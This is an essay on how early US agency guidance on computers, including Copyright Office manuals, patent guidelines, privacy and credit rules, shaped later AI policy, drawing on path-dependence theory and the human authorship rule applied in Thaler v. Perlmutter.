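# How early agency guidance on computers shaped later AI policy

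## What agency guidance is and how it acquires authority

In 1965, the U.S. Copyright Office staff who checked applications noted in the *Annual Report of the Examining Division* that computers had begun to produce works for registration, and that the crucial question was whether a human being was the author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, relied on the Office's position from that period when it held that an artificial intelligence (AI) system cannot be an author under US copyright law.

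From the 1960s on, government officials in copyright, patents, privacy, consumer credit and banking had to work out how existing law applied to computer programs, stored records and automated decisions. Several of the categories they settled on still govern AI. Much of what they wrote was guidance, which states how an agency reads the law or will apply it but does not itself have the force of law. An agency's doctrine consists of the settled positions in its manuals, guidelines, circulars, reports and regulations. Whether early doctrine caused the later rules on AI or merely preceded them depends partly on how a document with no legal force gains authority.

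### Five kinds of document

A statute comes from the legislature, binds everyone, including the agency, and changes only when the legislature amends it. A legislative rule is a regulation that an agency makes under power a statute gives it. In the US, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 usually requires the agency to publish a draft and take public comments first. The final rule binds the public and the agency like law, and the agency normally has to repeat the procedure to change it.

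Agencies can issue guidance without the notice-and-comment process that regulations usually require. The Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo, in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), traces this difference to the Administrative Procedure Act's exemptions for "general statements of policy" and "interpretative rules". Guidance includes circulars, bulletins, memos, enforcement manuals and lists of frequently asked questions, and estimates of its volume range from twenty to two hundred pages for every page of regulation. Officially it is only a suggestion, and an agency can replace it far more quickly than a regulation. Courts agree that policy statements bind nobody, but many decisions let an agency apply an interpretative rule as rigidly as a regulation.

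An examination manual is guidance that an office addresses to its own staff. In the preface to its *Compendium of Copyright Office Practices* (1967), the U.S. Copyright Office told examiners that the manual was not a book of "rules" and that its practices were open to constant review. In the third edition, the U.S. Copyright Office (2014) similarly said that the manual lacks the force of law and does not bind even the Office's own staff. Patent examiners work from similar documents. In its *Request for Comments on Proposed Utility Examination Guidelines*, the Patent and Trademark Office invited comments by a February 1995 deadline, although it reasoned that guidelines on internal practice were exempt from the APA's comment procedure.

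An advisory committee report has the least formal weight. A legislature or a department appoints the members, they publish recommendations, and the committee usually dissolves. Its report binds nobody and changes the law only if someone with the power to change the law adopts it. Congress set up one such committee in 1974, the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works, to study computers and photocopying.

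Even judges mix up these labels. The D.C. Circuit called the Copyright Office's manual "regulations" and wrote that the Office had updated them in 1973 to require a human author. Yet IP Mall's *Compendium I & II*, a reference page for lawyers, cites the same court's 1991 decision in *Kugel v. United States* for the point that internal manuals do not have the force of law. The court's error made a staff manual seem more authoritative than the people who wrote it had intended.

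### Why guidance binds in practice

Workload explains much of why officials follow guidance. In fiscal 1965 the Copyright Office's Examining Division had 63 budgeted positions and made about 294,000 registrations, roughly 4,700 for each position. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the present load as about half a million applications a year. Examiners with workloads like these look up the answer in the guidance. Parrillo adds that officials face outside pressure to be consistent, because firms, advocacy groups and Congress all complain when similar cases come out differently.

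*Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, urges courts to separate the effect of guidance inside an agency from its effect on the public. The distinction is legally sensible, but an applicant may hardly notice it, because they will still be refused if the guidance requires every examiner to refuse.

Applicants then plan around what the staff will do. The pressure to follow guidance is easiest to see where a person needs an office's approval to get something of value, such as a patent or a copyright registration. Parrillo interviewed 135 people in and around the agencies and found that this pressure was often overwhelming, though not universal, and rarely resulted from bad faith.

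Complying with guidance is also usually cheaper than suing. Jason Allen made a picture with the AI image generator Midjourney, edited it, and tried to register the whole image. The Copyright Office argued in its 2026 filing that he could probably have gotten a registration if he had disclaimed the part Midjourney generated. Allen declined and went to court. An applicant who only wants the certificate makes the disclaimer, so no court reviews the rule.

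Parrillo judges that only a tiny, unrepresentative fraction of guidance is ever likely to reach a court. IP Mall searched a database some time after 1998 and found fewer than fifty court citations of the Copyright Office's manual, compared with almost five hundred of the main patent manual. So when a rule goes unchallenged for a long time, that is weak evidence that the rule was right, or even that the people subject to it agreed with it.

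### How US courts weigh an agency's reading

In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), employees wanted pay for hours they had spent waiting. The Supreme Court held that some waiting could count as work and, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024), relied on guidance from the official who administered the wage law. The Court did not treat the guidance as binding, but gave it weight according to how thoroughly the agency had considered the matter, how good its reasoning was, and how consistent the guidance was with the agency's earlier and later statements.

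*Chevron* (1984) went much further. The dispute was over whether the Environmental Protection Agency could let states treat all the polluting equipment in one industrial grouping as a single "stationary source". Under the Court's two-step test, a judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If it had, the statute controlled. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even one the judge would not have chosen. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* lists the assumptions behind this rule: that ambiguity amounts to a delegation of power, that agencies know their statutes better than courts do, and that they answer to the voters. *Chevron* mattered for old doctrine because it let an agency change its interpretation. The EPA had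 done so, and the Court deferred to its latest reading.

Courts did not generally give manuals and similar guidance this deference. In *Christensen v. Harris County* (2000), the Court held that such guidance carries weight only to the extent that it persuades, which is the *Skidmore* standard. The Copyright Office quotes both cases in its manual. But an agency that wanted to replace its old reading of a statute could put the new one in a legislative rule and expect judges to defer.

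That route narrowed on June 28, 2024, when the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still consult the agency, and the Court said an agency's reading is especially useful if the agency issued it at about the time of the statute and has held it consistently since. The Court traced this kind of respect back to an 1827 case. It also recalled a 1944 decision in which the justices declined to follow an official's view, partly because that view had "hardly seasoned" into settled practice.

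An office that interpreted a new statute in the 1970s, with the computers of the day in mind, may now want a different reading for AI. Before 2024, it could write a rule, and courts would accept the new reading if it was permissible. Now courts give the old reading more weight because it is long-standing and consistent, and they count the change against the office. The Supreme Court also left in place earlier decisions that had upheld agency actions under *Chevron*, which further protects some older readings.

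This tilt has limits. A judge who thinks the old reading is wrong must still reject it. Courts also weigh thoroughness and reasoning under *Skidmore*, so guidance that an office wrote after seeing very few examples should carry less weight. And where Congress has expressly let an agency define a term, or do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable", the agency keeps some discretion. The Copyright Office argued for further protection in its 2026 filing, maintaining that applying a settled legal standard to the facts of an application does not raise *Loper Bright*, and that courts should continue to review such decisions deferentially. If judges accept this, offices will have one more reason to present their decisions as applications of an old standard.

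Courts' preference for agency readings issued soon after a statute is passed does not always help old guidance, either. The Copyright Office's 1965 remarks about computers came more than half a century after the 1909 copyright statute then in force. The D.C. Circuit instead reached the Office's reading through ratification by re-enactment, a court's inference that a legislature which reuses a word adopts the settled meaning an agency had given it. Congress kept the word "author" when it passed a new Copyright Act in 1976. By then, the court reasoned, the Office's view that an author must be human was well settled, so Congress had adopted it. Citing *Loper Bright*, the judges exercised their own judgment rather than deferring to the Office, and used its old statements as evidence of what Congress meant.

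Before 1976 the Office could have rewritten its manual whenever it liked. Under the court's reasoning, the manual's reading is now part of the statute, and only Congress can change it. This inference depends on the reading having been "well-settled", and the evidence for that was thin: an annual report, a staff manual, and the discussions of a commission whose final report appeared two years after the Act. The court would probably have reached the same result without the inference, because it had other grounds, mainly provisions on authors' lifespans, heirs and signatures that make little sense for a machine.

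### The founding documents

| Field and year | Document | Kind | Category | Source of the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright, 1964 | Copyright Office announcement on computer programs | Guidance | A program can be registered as a "book" | Agency |
| Copyright, 1965 | Examining Division report | Agency report | Computer as instrument or as author | Agency |
| Copyright, 1973 | Copyright Office manual, first edition as revised | Examination manual | Human authorship rule: only material originating with a human being can be registered | Agency |
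| Patents, 1966 | Patent Office draft guidelines on programs | Draft guidance | Mental steps doctrine: no patent on a process a person could carry out by thought | Courts |
| Patents, 1968 | Patent Office final guidelines on programs | Guidance | The same | Courts |
| Privacy, 1973 | *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, for the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare | Advisory committee report | Fair information practices: principles for handling personal data | Committee |
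| Privacy, 1974 | US Privacy Act | Statute | System of records: records retrieved by a person's name or identifier | Legislature |
| Privacy, 1975 | Office of Management and Budget guidelines on the Privacy Act | Guidance | The same, with detail on its application | Legislature |
| Privacy, 1978 | French data protection law | Statute | Solely automated decision: a serious decision without meaningful human involvement | Legislature |
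| Credit, 1974 and 1976 | Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its amendments | Statute | Adverse action notice: reasons owed to a refused applicant | Legislature |
| Credit, 1977 | Federal Reserve Board's revised Regulation B | Legislative rule | Statistically sound credit scoring system: a standard in the 1976 amendments, which the Board defined | Legislature |
| Bank models, 2000 | Bulletin on model validation from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank supervisor | Guidance | Validation of quantitative models | Agency |
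| Bank models, 2011 | Joint guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller | Guidance | Model risk management: building, checking and monitoring models | Agency |

Agencies created the categories used in copyright and bank supervision, but elsewhere they mostly worked with categories that others had made. In credit, for example, Congress required scoring systems that consider age to be statistically sound, and left the Federal Reserve Board to define what that meant. The last column simplifies, because the Copyright Office was interpreting a word that Congress had used since 1790. The Patent Office also took its idea about thought processes from the courts, though the Office itself applied the idea to software. *Hybrid Subject Matter* recounts that the Office's 1966 draft treated a program, considered as a process, as only a series of mathematical or mental steps.

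Any claim that agency guidance caused a later AI policy depends on where the legal duty came from. A US lender that rejects an applicant based on an AI model must give reasons because Congress required it. Agency doctrine may have shaped what counts as an adequate reason, but it did not create the duty.

### What "before the technology matured" means

Premature doctrine is doctrine an agency issued before anyone knew how a technology would ordinarily be used. The term refers only to timing, so such doctrine can turn out well or badly.

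The number of cases an agency has seen is the simplest measure of its experience, and the Copyright Office had seen few involving computers by the mid-1960s. It announced in May 1964 that it would register computer programs. In the following fiscal year it registered sixteen, about one in every 18,000 registrations, and twelve of those came in the last three months. It had even less experience with works made by computers. It had received an application for a musical composition in an earlier year, and later applications for an abstract drawing and some compilations. By January 2025, the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material.

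Officials admitted their uncertainty at the time. The 1978 *Final Report* of the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works reprints part of the Copyright Office's 1964 announcement, in which the Office called both of the underlying legal questions "doubtful" and resolved them in favor of registration. In 1967 a House committee wrote of "the dangers of legislating prematurely in this area of exploding technology". Senator John McClellan said the same year that Congress lacked the information for an informed judgment, and proposed a study commission. Congress could wait for such a study, but the Office had to accept or reject the applications it had already received.

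Whether guidance counts as early depends on the technology. Bank supervisors' 2011 guidance was early for large language models, which nobody had yet built, but not for the statistical methods banks then used, because supervisors already had long experience with quantitative models. The Copyright Office's 1965 remarks were early even for ordinary computers.

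## Theory: when an early rule locks in later ones

Issuing a rule early would matter little if officials could replace it just as easily later. Social scientists call it path dependence when early choices change which later choices are likely or feasible. In the extreme case, called lock-in, no single decision-maker is willing to take on the burden of abandoning an earlier choice, even if another choice would be better. Economists developed these ideas in the 1980s to explain why some technologies are adopted over others, and political scientists and lawyers then borrowed them.

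### From keyboards to institutions

The best-known example is the typewriter. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why computer keyboards still start with the letters QWERTY. The inventor Christopher Sholes and mechanics at the Remington company had settled the layout by about 1873, after much rearranging of keys to stop the typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were probably only about 5,000 of these typewriters in the United States, and by the mid-1890s better engineering had removed the reason for the layout. In David's account, QWERTY lasted because of touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. Employers bought machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that most employers had. Rival manufacturers adopted QWERTY because changing the keys on their machines was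 much cheaper than retraining typists.

David drew three conditions for lock-in from this story. The parts of a system must fit together, the system must get cheaper for each user as it spreads, and people must have made investments in it that they cannot easily undo.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In the model, random early events can commit an economy to a technology that is not the most efficient, and ordinary taxes or subsidies will not easily dislodge it. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) reproduces Arthur's figures. The first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B. Each technology's payoff rises with its own adoptions, to 13 for either after 30, and to 20 for A and 34 for B after 100. The first person picks A, which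 makes A more attractive to the second person, so B never gets the adopters it needs to overtake A.

The political scientist Paul Pierson applied the argument to politics in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He restricts the term "path dependence" to processes in which each step makes another step in the same direction more likely. Following Arthur, he lists four sources of this feedback: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from doing what others do, and expectations about what others will choose. He thinks political institutions are even harder to redirect than markets. They rarely face competitors that could replace them, and it is often unclear which policy caused a failure. The drawbacks of a change would fall on elected officials now, while most of the benefits would come after they left office. Some designers also make rules hard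 to undo because they expect their opponents to hold power one day.

Precedent can also lock in early rules. Sourgens (2016), in *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law*, treats a 2001 article by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway as the classic statement of this idea. On his account, Hathaway showed that courts can entrench policies nobody fully considered, simply because of the order in which questions reached them. If the first disputes over a new technology are unusual, the rule judges make for them may govern the ordinary disputes that follow.

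Sourgens defends path dependence, arguing that law built on precedent stays open to new facts and lets a society improve itself in slow but lasting steps. This argument seems more persuasive for courts, where the parties have a strong incentive to point out what is new, than for an office whose examiners sort thousands of applications into categories already in their manual.

### The Pólya urn

David and Pierson illustrate path dependence with a random process called the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one ball of color A and one of color B. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same color, and repeats the process.

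Suppose 8 of the first 10 draws are A. The urn now holds 9 A balls and 3 B balls, so the chance of drawing A next is 9/12, or 75%. The expected long-run share of A is also 75%. To see why, let the urn hold *n* balls, of which a share *s* are A. After one more draw, the expected share is

(*sn* + *s*) / (*n* + 1) = *s*

because the draw adds an A ball with probability *s*. The expected share therefore stays where it is, however many draws follow. This is an average over many possible futures, and the share in any one urn would typically end up about 12 percentage points away from it. But B has only about a 3% chance of ending up in the majority.

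If one of the eight A draws had been a B, the urn would hold 8 A and 4 B, and the expected share of A would be 67%. After 1,000 draws, the urn holds 1,002 balls, and one more draw changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If an agency's decisions worked like this, the sixteen computer programs the Copyright Office registered in fiscal 1965 would have influenced its practice far more than any sixteen it registered later.

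In this simple version, both colors keep a share of the urn. David cites a theorem by Arthur and two coauthors for urns with stronger feedback, in which one color's share approaches 100%. Agency doctrine is often closer to the urns with stronger feedback, since an office usually has one official reading of a word at a time.

Law also differs from the urn model because a legislature or high court can discard accumulated precedent all at once, as the Supreme Court did in 2024 when it overruled *Chevron* after forty years. Pierson grants that governments can sometimes move everyone to a new path together, citing Britain's shift to the metric system. But he considers that a modest case, because the change itself was fairly easy and the main difficulty was getting everyone to make it at the same time. He expects such shifts to be rare where the change itself is hard.

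Another difference is that officials have reasons for their decisions, and the same reasons may lead their successors to the same answer. This makes it hard to infer path dependence from a consistent record. Suppose a second urn has a fixed share of A balls, picked at random between 0 and 100%, and nobody adds balls to it. Early draws from this urn don't influence later ones. Yet both urns produce any given sequence of draws with the same probability, so someone who sees a single sequence cannot tell which urn it came from. Likewise, we would expect fifty years of consistent agency decisions whether the early decisions caused the later ones or some constant reason caused them all.

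### What holds an agency to its earlier choice

Compliance costs are the most obvious mechanism. Firms and applicants build forms, software, contracts and record systems around a rule. Pierson points out that these adaptations remain useful, so economists' usual advice to ignore sunk costs (money already spent that cannot be recovered) fits badly here. Anyone who abandons them must buy replacements before benefiting from the new rule. A firm that opposed a rule at first may therefore defend it ten years later.

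An agency's trained staff play the same role as the typists in David's keyboard example. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David 1994) compares the information channels and codes that an organization needs to function with highly durable capital equipment. An examination manual is one such code. Examiners learn its categories, application forms ask for the facts those categories require, and supervisors check work against them. Reprinting the manual costs almost nothing, but changing its categories also means retraining examiners, revising forms and changing how supervisors check work.

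Officials also copy from one document to another. The nearest research concerns private contracts. In *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, Kahan and Klausner (1996) attribute standard terms partly to learning and network benefits, and also discuss the biases of the people who draft them. An official who borrows an existing definition can get similar benefits, since other people already know how to apply it. But the earliest text does not necessarily become the standard. Liebowitz and Margolis report a study by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein of US state laws on limited liability companies. The states tended strongly toward uniform provisions, but the first version of a provision was not especially likely to be the one they settled on.

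Judges give extra weight to an agency's reading of a statute if it is old and consistent, whereas typewriter buyers did not choose QWERTY because it was old. Through ratification by re-enactment, judges can also treat the agency's reading as part of the statute. *The Path Dependence of the Law* argues that precedent limits how far judges can adjust to new conditions and may also keep them from noticing those conditions, because a judge who sees nothing new in a case has less need to justify the decision. Judges could therefore overlook what is new about an AI system that an agency has put in an old category.

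### The case against lock-in

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that claims of harmful lock-in are mostly wrong. In 1995, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separated three claims that they accused other writers of running together:

- First-degree path dependence means that an early choice persists but does no harm. Their example is someone who parts their hair on the left one day and does so for life.
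- Second-degree path dependence means that the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known this when making it. People may regret the result, but given what they knew, it was not inefficient.
- Third-degree path dependence means that a better and feasible alternative is or was known, its benefits exceed its costs, and people still fail to take it.

Only the third is an error that can be fixed. They count the cost of organizing a switch like any other cost, so staying put is not a mistake if getting everyone to move would cost more than the move is worth.

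Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that markets usually prevent third-degree cases. In Arthur's example, whoever owned technology B could pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money later from its larger benefits. Buyers who expect a hundred others to join them will also pick B from the start. In the QWERTY case, David had repeated a US Navy finding that retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival keyboard paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found that Dvorak himself had supervised the Navy study, and that other studies showed little or no advantage for his keyboard. These findings badly weaken the most famous example of lock-in, but they do not refute the general mechanism.

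Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is weaker for law. Nobody owns the legal definition of an author, so nobody can make money by subsidizing a better one. Pierson makes this point about institutions in general. Liebowitz and Margolis concede in their 1998 article that they are "less sanguine" about avoiding these problems "where law evolves from law".

The critics also disagree about whether the three degrees are useful. David's *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997) called the scheme of limited use for studying history and potentially misleading for policy. Pierson accepts that policymakers need to know which errors they can fix, but notes that an unavoidable mistake can still explain why a society took one direction rather than another.

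A first-degree case is enough to show that early agency guidance caused a later rule. Whether the guidance did avoidable harm is a separate question. Premature doctrine will often be a second-degree case, since an official in 1964 could hardly have planned for image generators. It becomes a third-degree case if officials learn of a better rule whose benefits would outweigh the burden of switching, and keep the old one anyway.

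### Four tests for the historical cases

A claim that an early agency document shaped a later rule on AI should face four questions.

1. Does the later text cite or copy the earlier one? Early doctrine can only influence later doctrine by some route, and a citation, a shared definition or a repeated mistake reveals one. A missing citation proves less, because officials absorb categories in training and may not remember where they came from.
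2. Was a real alternative on the table at the time? An urn that starts with balls of only one color has only one possible outcome. Rejected drafts, dissents and public comments show whether officials had a choice, and whether they could have known that another rule was better.
3. Would the later rule have come out the same anyway? This is the problem of the two urns. If the statute's wording or a widely shared belief would have led to the same rule, the early document came first without making a difference.
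4. What would leaving cost? John Bell's *Path Dependence and Legal Development* argues that the scope for change depends heavily on how many other parts of the law rest on a rule. Retraining, new systems and the effort of passing a statute add to the bill.

Documents can largely answer the questions about copying and alternatives. They also give some evidence on the cost of leaving an early rule, although firms and agencies that dislike a change have good reason to exaggerate its cost.

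Documents alone cannot show whether a later rule would have been the same without the early one. In a reply to his critics, David accepts that judging how much path dependence matters involves difficult choices about what would have happened otherwise. The grounds a court gives besides the early rule offer a hint, though the judges in *Thaler* already knew the Copyright Office's long-standing position when they set out theirs. Better evidence comes from countries that had different rules when the same technology arrived, or from a sudden change in one rule while other conditions stayed much the same. But countries differ in many other ways, so some doubt will usually remain.

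### When to write the rule

If early rules tend to stick, agencies have a reason to wait until they know more, but waiting can make a technology harder to control. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes it, regulators at first know too little about a technology's harms to control it well, because the effects only become evident as people build, deploy and scale it. Once the effects are clear, the technology is part of economic and social life and is hard to control. Path dependence makes the dilemma worse, since an early rule can become as entrenched as the technology.

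One response is to act early but informally. Instead of issuing a regulation or bringing a formal case, an agency can warn that it may act against a practice. Wu (2011) defends such warnings in *Agency Threats*. He thinks they are most useful under "high uncertainty", such as just after a technology or business model is invented, and much harder to justify in a settled industry. Brito (2014) objects that agencies often use informal documents to avoid executive review and other checks on their power. Wu's proposal works best if the warning stays provisional, but Parrillo's interviews suggest that people who need an agency's approval often have to treat its guidance as binding.

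In 2014 the legal scholar Nathan Cortez argued against Wu's approach, favoring early rules that are binding but temporary. An expiry date reverses the usual default, so that a rule ends unless someone acts to keep it. In the urn, this would mean removing the old balls on a schedule. *The Innovation State* (2015) likewise recommends sunset clauses for fast-moving technologies, along with experimental regulations and "sunrise" clauses, which delay a rule until the technology is ready for it. Expiry dates may achieve less than their supporters hope, because renewal can become routine. A judge might even see a rule that an agency had renewed four times as more settled than one it had never revisited.

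The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Regulators in Cyberia* attributes the technology sector's rapid growth to its having few rules, and advises regulators that sometimes the best response is to "watch and wait". Waiting also lets courts apply general law to real disputes, so nobody has to predict how people will use a technology. But *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) argues that while an agency collects the information it needs to justify a rule, young companies consolidate and gain enough political power to block the rule. It proposes letting agencies impose a moratorium on a risky technology while they organize experiments to learn about it.

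This debate mostly concerns agencies that can choose when to act, as bank supervisors could to some extent. A copyright or patent office has to answer its applicants, but it can choose how broadly to decide. It can rule only on the application in front of it and record its doubts, or it can announce a category that will also cover similar applications later.

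## The record in copyright: whether a computer can be an author

When the U.S. Copyright Office received its first computer-made works, its examiners recorded their doubts but did not announce a category for such works. By 1973 the Office had adopted the human authorship rule that it now applies to AI. The rule's wording has barely changed since, but views about what a computer contributes to a work have changed much more, and most current disputes are about that contribution.

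### What the examiners wrote in 1965

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report of the Examining Division, Copyright Office* (1965) deals with "authorship by computer" in two paragraphs. The examiners had received a musical composition, an abstract drawing and some compilations, and they expected to receive more such works. They did not say whether they had registered any.

The examiners rejected the simplest policy, refusing anything made with a computer. They pointed out that a typewriter is a machine too, and that typing a manuscript does not make it uncopyrightable. The Office therefore could not take a "categorical position" against works in which a computer had played some part. To the examiners, the deciding question was whether the computer was merely a human author's instrument or a machine had conceived and executed the work.

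The examiners also expected the Office to register some works that it would have refused had it known how they were made, because applications would not always reveal this. They could only plan to refuse a machine's work if they already believed that an author had to be human. They were unsure whether they could tell, in a given case, who or what had created the work.

Abraham Kaminstein, the Register of Copyrights and head of the Office, published a reworked version in his annual report to Congress in 1966. He was more cautious than his examiners, writing that their crucial question "appears to be" the crucial one and that a work needed only to be "basically" one of human authorship. The examiners had asked who conceived and executed a work as a whole, but Kaminstein asked this about "the traditional elements of authorship in the work", such as its literary or musical expression. His version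 lets officials examine a work piece by piece and credit some parts to a person and others to a machine, which is how the Office now handles AI material. The Office quoted Kaminstein's sentence in its 2025 report on AI, in a passage that Boucher reproduces in a blog post.

### How the question became a rule

In the 1973 version of its manual, as quoted by the D.C. Circuit, the Office told examiners that a work must owe its "origin to a human agent" to count as the "writing of an author". This turned what examiners had assumed in 1965 into an instruction, but it gave them no way to decide when a computer is merely an instrument.

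The National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU) answered that question in its 1978 report. Congress had asked it to study, among other things, new works created by the "application or intervention" of automatic systems. The commission found no reasonable basis for thinking that a computer contributes authorship in any way. It called the computer an "inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter, that works only when a person activates it and does only what it is directed to do.

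The examiners had used the typewriter comparison to show that using a computer need not disqualify a work, but they still meant to ask of each work whether the computer had been only a tool. CONTU used the same comparison to show that a computer is never more than a tool, so the answer became the same for every work. This favored people who used computers, because if the machine contributes no authorship, any authorship in the work must belong to a person.

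The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, disagreed with CONTU in *Intellectual Property Rights in an Age of Electronics and Information* (1986), decades before image generators existed. The office said it was misleading to think of programs as inert in the way that cameras and typewriters are. It thought CONTU had assumed an answer to the question of whether someone who works interactively with a computer is using an instrument or working with a co-creator, and it considered that question open.

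The Copyright Office kept its rule and stated it more firmly over time. In the 1984 manual, it changed "human agent" to "human being" and wrote that the term "authorship" itself implies a human origin. This idea had started as an assumption among examiners, but a reader could now take it for the ordinary meaning of the word. In the current manual, the Office states that it "will refuse" a claim if a human being did not create the work. This covers works that a machine produces "randomly or automatically without any creative input or intervention from a human author".

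Read literally, "any" sets a low standard, which a person could meet by contributing something creative. In one of its letters refusing to register the picture at issue in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, however, the Office wrote that the work lacked "sufficient" creative input. The change in wording did not affect that application, since Stephen Thaler claimed no human input. But it matters a great deal to people who direct an AI system in detail, because the Office has to decide how much input is enough.

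### Applying the rule to AI

In February 2023, the Office made its first prominent decision on which parts of a work containing AI-generated material copyright protects. The work was *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated images. *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Office protected the text and the arrangement but not the images. This is Kaminstein's approach of dividing a work into elements.

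Less than four weeks later, the Office issued guidance for every work containing AI-generated material. According to IPWatchdog's *Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter Jumps into the Great AI Debate* (2024), applicants must disclose that they used AI and disclaim what it generated, and can then register the parts they created themselves. Sookman's *Understanding the copyrightability of AI* (2025) quotes two ways a person can add authorship to AI output, which are to select or arrange it creatively or to modify it enough. Under the guidance, the result can differ between tools because it depends on how each one operates and how the person used it.

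But in the guidance, the Office also compared prompts to instructions to a commissioned artist, which made them a poor basis for a copyright claim. Someone who asks an AI system for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare may get one, but the system will determine the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure.

The U.S. Copyright Office used disclaimers long before it applied them to AI output. In its 2026 filing to the Colorado court, the Office said that application forms in use as early as 1909 asked for the "New Matter in This Version" of a work. Applicants have long had to exclude public-domain text or an earlier edition in this way. The same procedure could handle AI output with very few changes, which made it easy for the Office to extend its old categories.

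In 2023 the Office also asked the public for comments and received more than 10,000, about half of which dealt with whether AI output can have copyright. The Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) reports that the vast majority of these commenters thought existing law was adequate and agreed that wholly AI-generated material has no copyright. They disagreed about how much a person must contribute. Their agreement on the basic rule supports it less than it seems to, because they may have agreed either because the rule is sensible or because they had spent their careers working with it.

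The Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the result to make them its authors. Its example was an image of a cat that it had generated from a prompt. The *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* by the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, lists details the prompt did not specify: the cat's breed, coloring, pose and expression, the clothes under its robe, and an out-of-place human hand. The Office also rejected the argument that repeatedly revising a prompt changes the analysis.

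The Office and CONTU agree that the machine is not an author, but they reach opposite results for the person using it. CONTU credited people with computer-made works because a computer did only what it was instructed to do, while the Office denies people credit for AI images because the software does so much without instruction. A change in technology can justify this reversal. The Office tied its finding on prompts to "current generally available technology" but attached no such condition to the human authorship rule. If AI tools come to follow instructions more closely, the Office can revise its finding on prompts without changing the rule.

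People who use AI can still register their works. The Copyright Office had registered "hundreds" of works with AI material by January 2025. *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026) reported more than 6,000 in April 2026. On May 12, the current Register, Shira Perlmutter, told a Senate subcommittee that the total was more than 7,000 (Perlmutter, 2026, *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*). At least 6,000 of these must have been registered in the sixteen months after January 2025. The Office issued 415,780 registrations of all kinds in fiscal 2025 (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025), so disclosed AI material now appears in roughly 1% of registrations.

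Applicants disclaimed the AI material in all 7,000 registrations, so the count does not measure how often AI output itself gets protection. It also leaves out everyone who used AI without disclosing it (the problem the examiners foresaw in 1965) and anyone who gave up on registering rather than disclaim the AI material.

### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*: can a machine be the only author?

In 2019 computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the picture's sole author and himself as its owner. The Office refused. He asked it to reconsider twice, and both times he confirmed that the picture lacked traditional human authorship. He first argued in court that he was the author himself because he had made and used the machine. The district court held that he had raised this argument too late,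 and the D.C. Circuit did not consider it. The judges therefore had to decide only whether a machine can be an author on its own.

The Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author". The court pointed to seven features of the statute:

1. Copyright belongs to the author as soon as a work exists, so an author needs the legal capacity to own property.
2. Protection generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Where the Act uses fixed terms instead, of 95 or 120 years, they approximate how long a human might live.
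3. After an author's death, a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren can exercise the author's right to end earlier transfers of the copyright.
4. An owner who transfers a copyright must sign a document.
5. The Act protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and a machine has neither.
6. Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions, and machines intend nothing.
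7. Wherever the Act mentions machines, the context shows that they are tools, with owners who maintain and repair them.

The court argued that these provisions, taken together, make sense only if authors are human. It did not treat any of them as a test that every author must pass. An author may have no children, for example, and in the nineteenth century married women wrote works that qualified for copyright even though the law prevented them from owning the copyrights.

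Some of the seven points are weaker than others. The fifth concerns a provision under which nationality and domicile do not matter, so it seems odd to exclude machines for lacking them. The second and third are open to the objection that companies have no lifespans or families either, yet the Act treats an employer as the author of what its employees create. The court replied that an employer is only "considered" the author, which it took to mean that rights in something a human created pass to the employer at once. This reading depends heavily on one word, but it is fair. Thaler's alternative would have required judges to apply provisions about an author's widow to a machine, and his evidence for the ordinary meaning of "author" was a dictionary definition from 2023.

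The court then inferred, on the principle of ratification by re-enactment, that Congress had adopted the Office's reading of "author". It thought the inference applied with "double force" because CONTU had reached the same conclusion.

Kaminstein's report, which the court cited first, is weak evidence that the question was settled. The court quoted his sentence only up to the words "assisting instrument". In the rest of it, he asked whether a machine had actually conceived and executed the elements of authorship, so the full sentence leaves the question open. The examiners' report from the year before supports the court better, because the examiners plainly expected to refuse machine-made works. But they had written it for the Librarian of Congress, and the court did not cite it.

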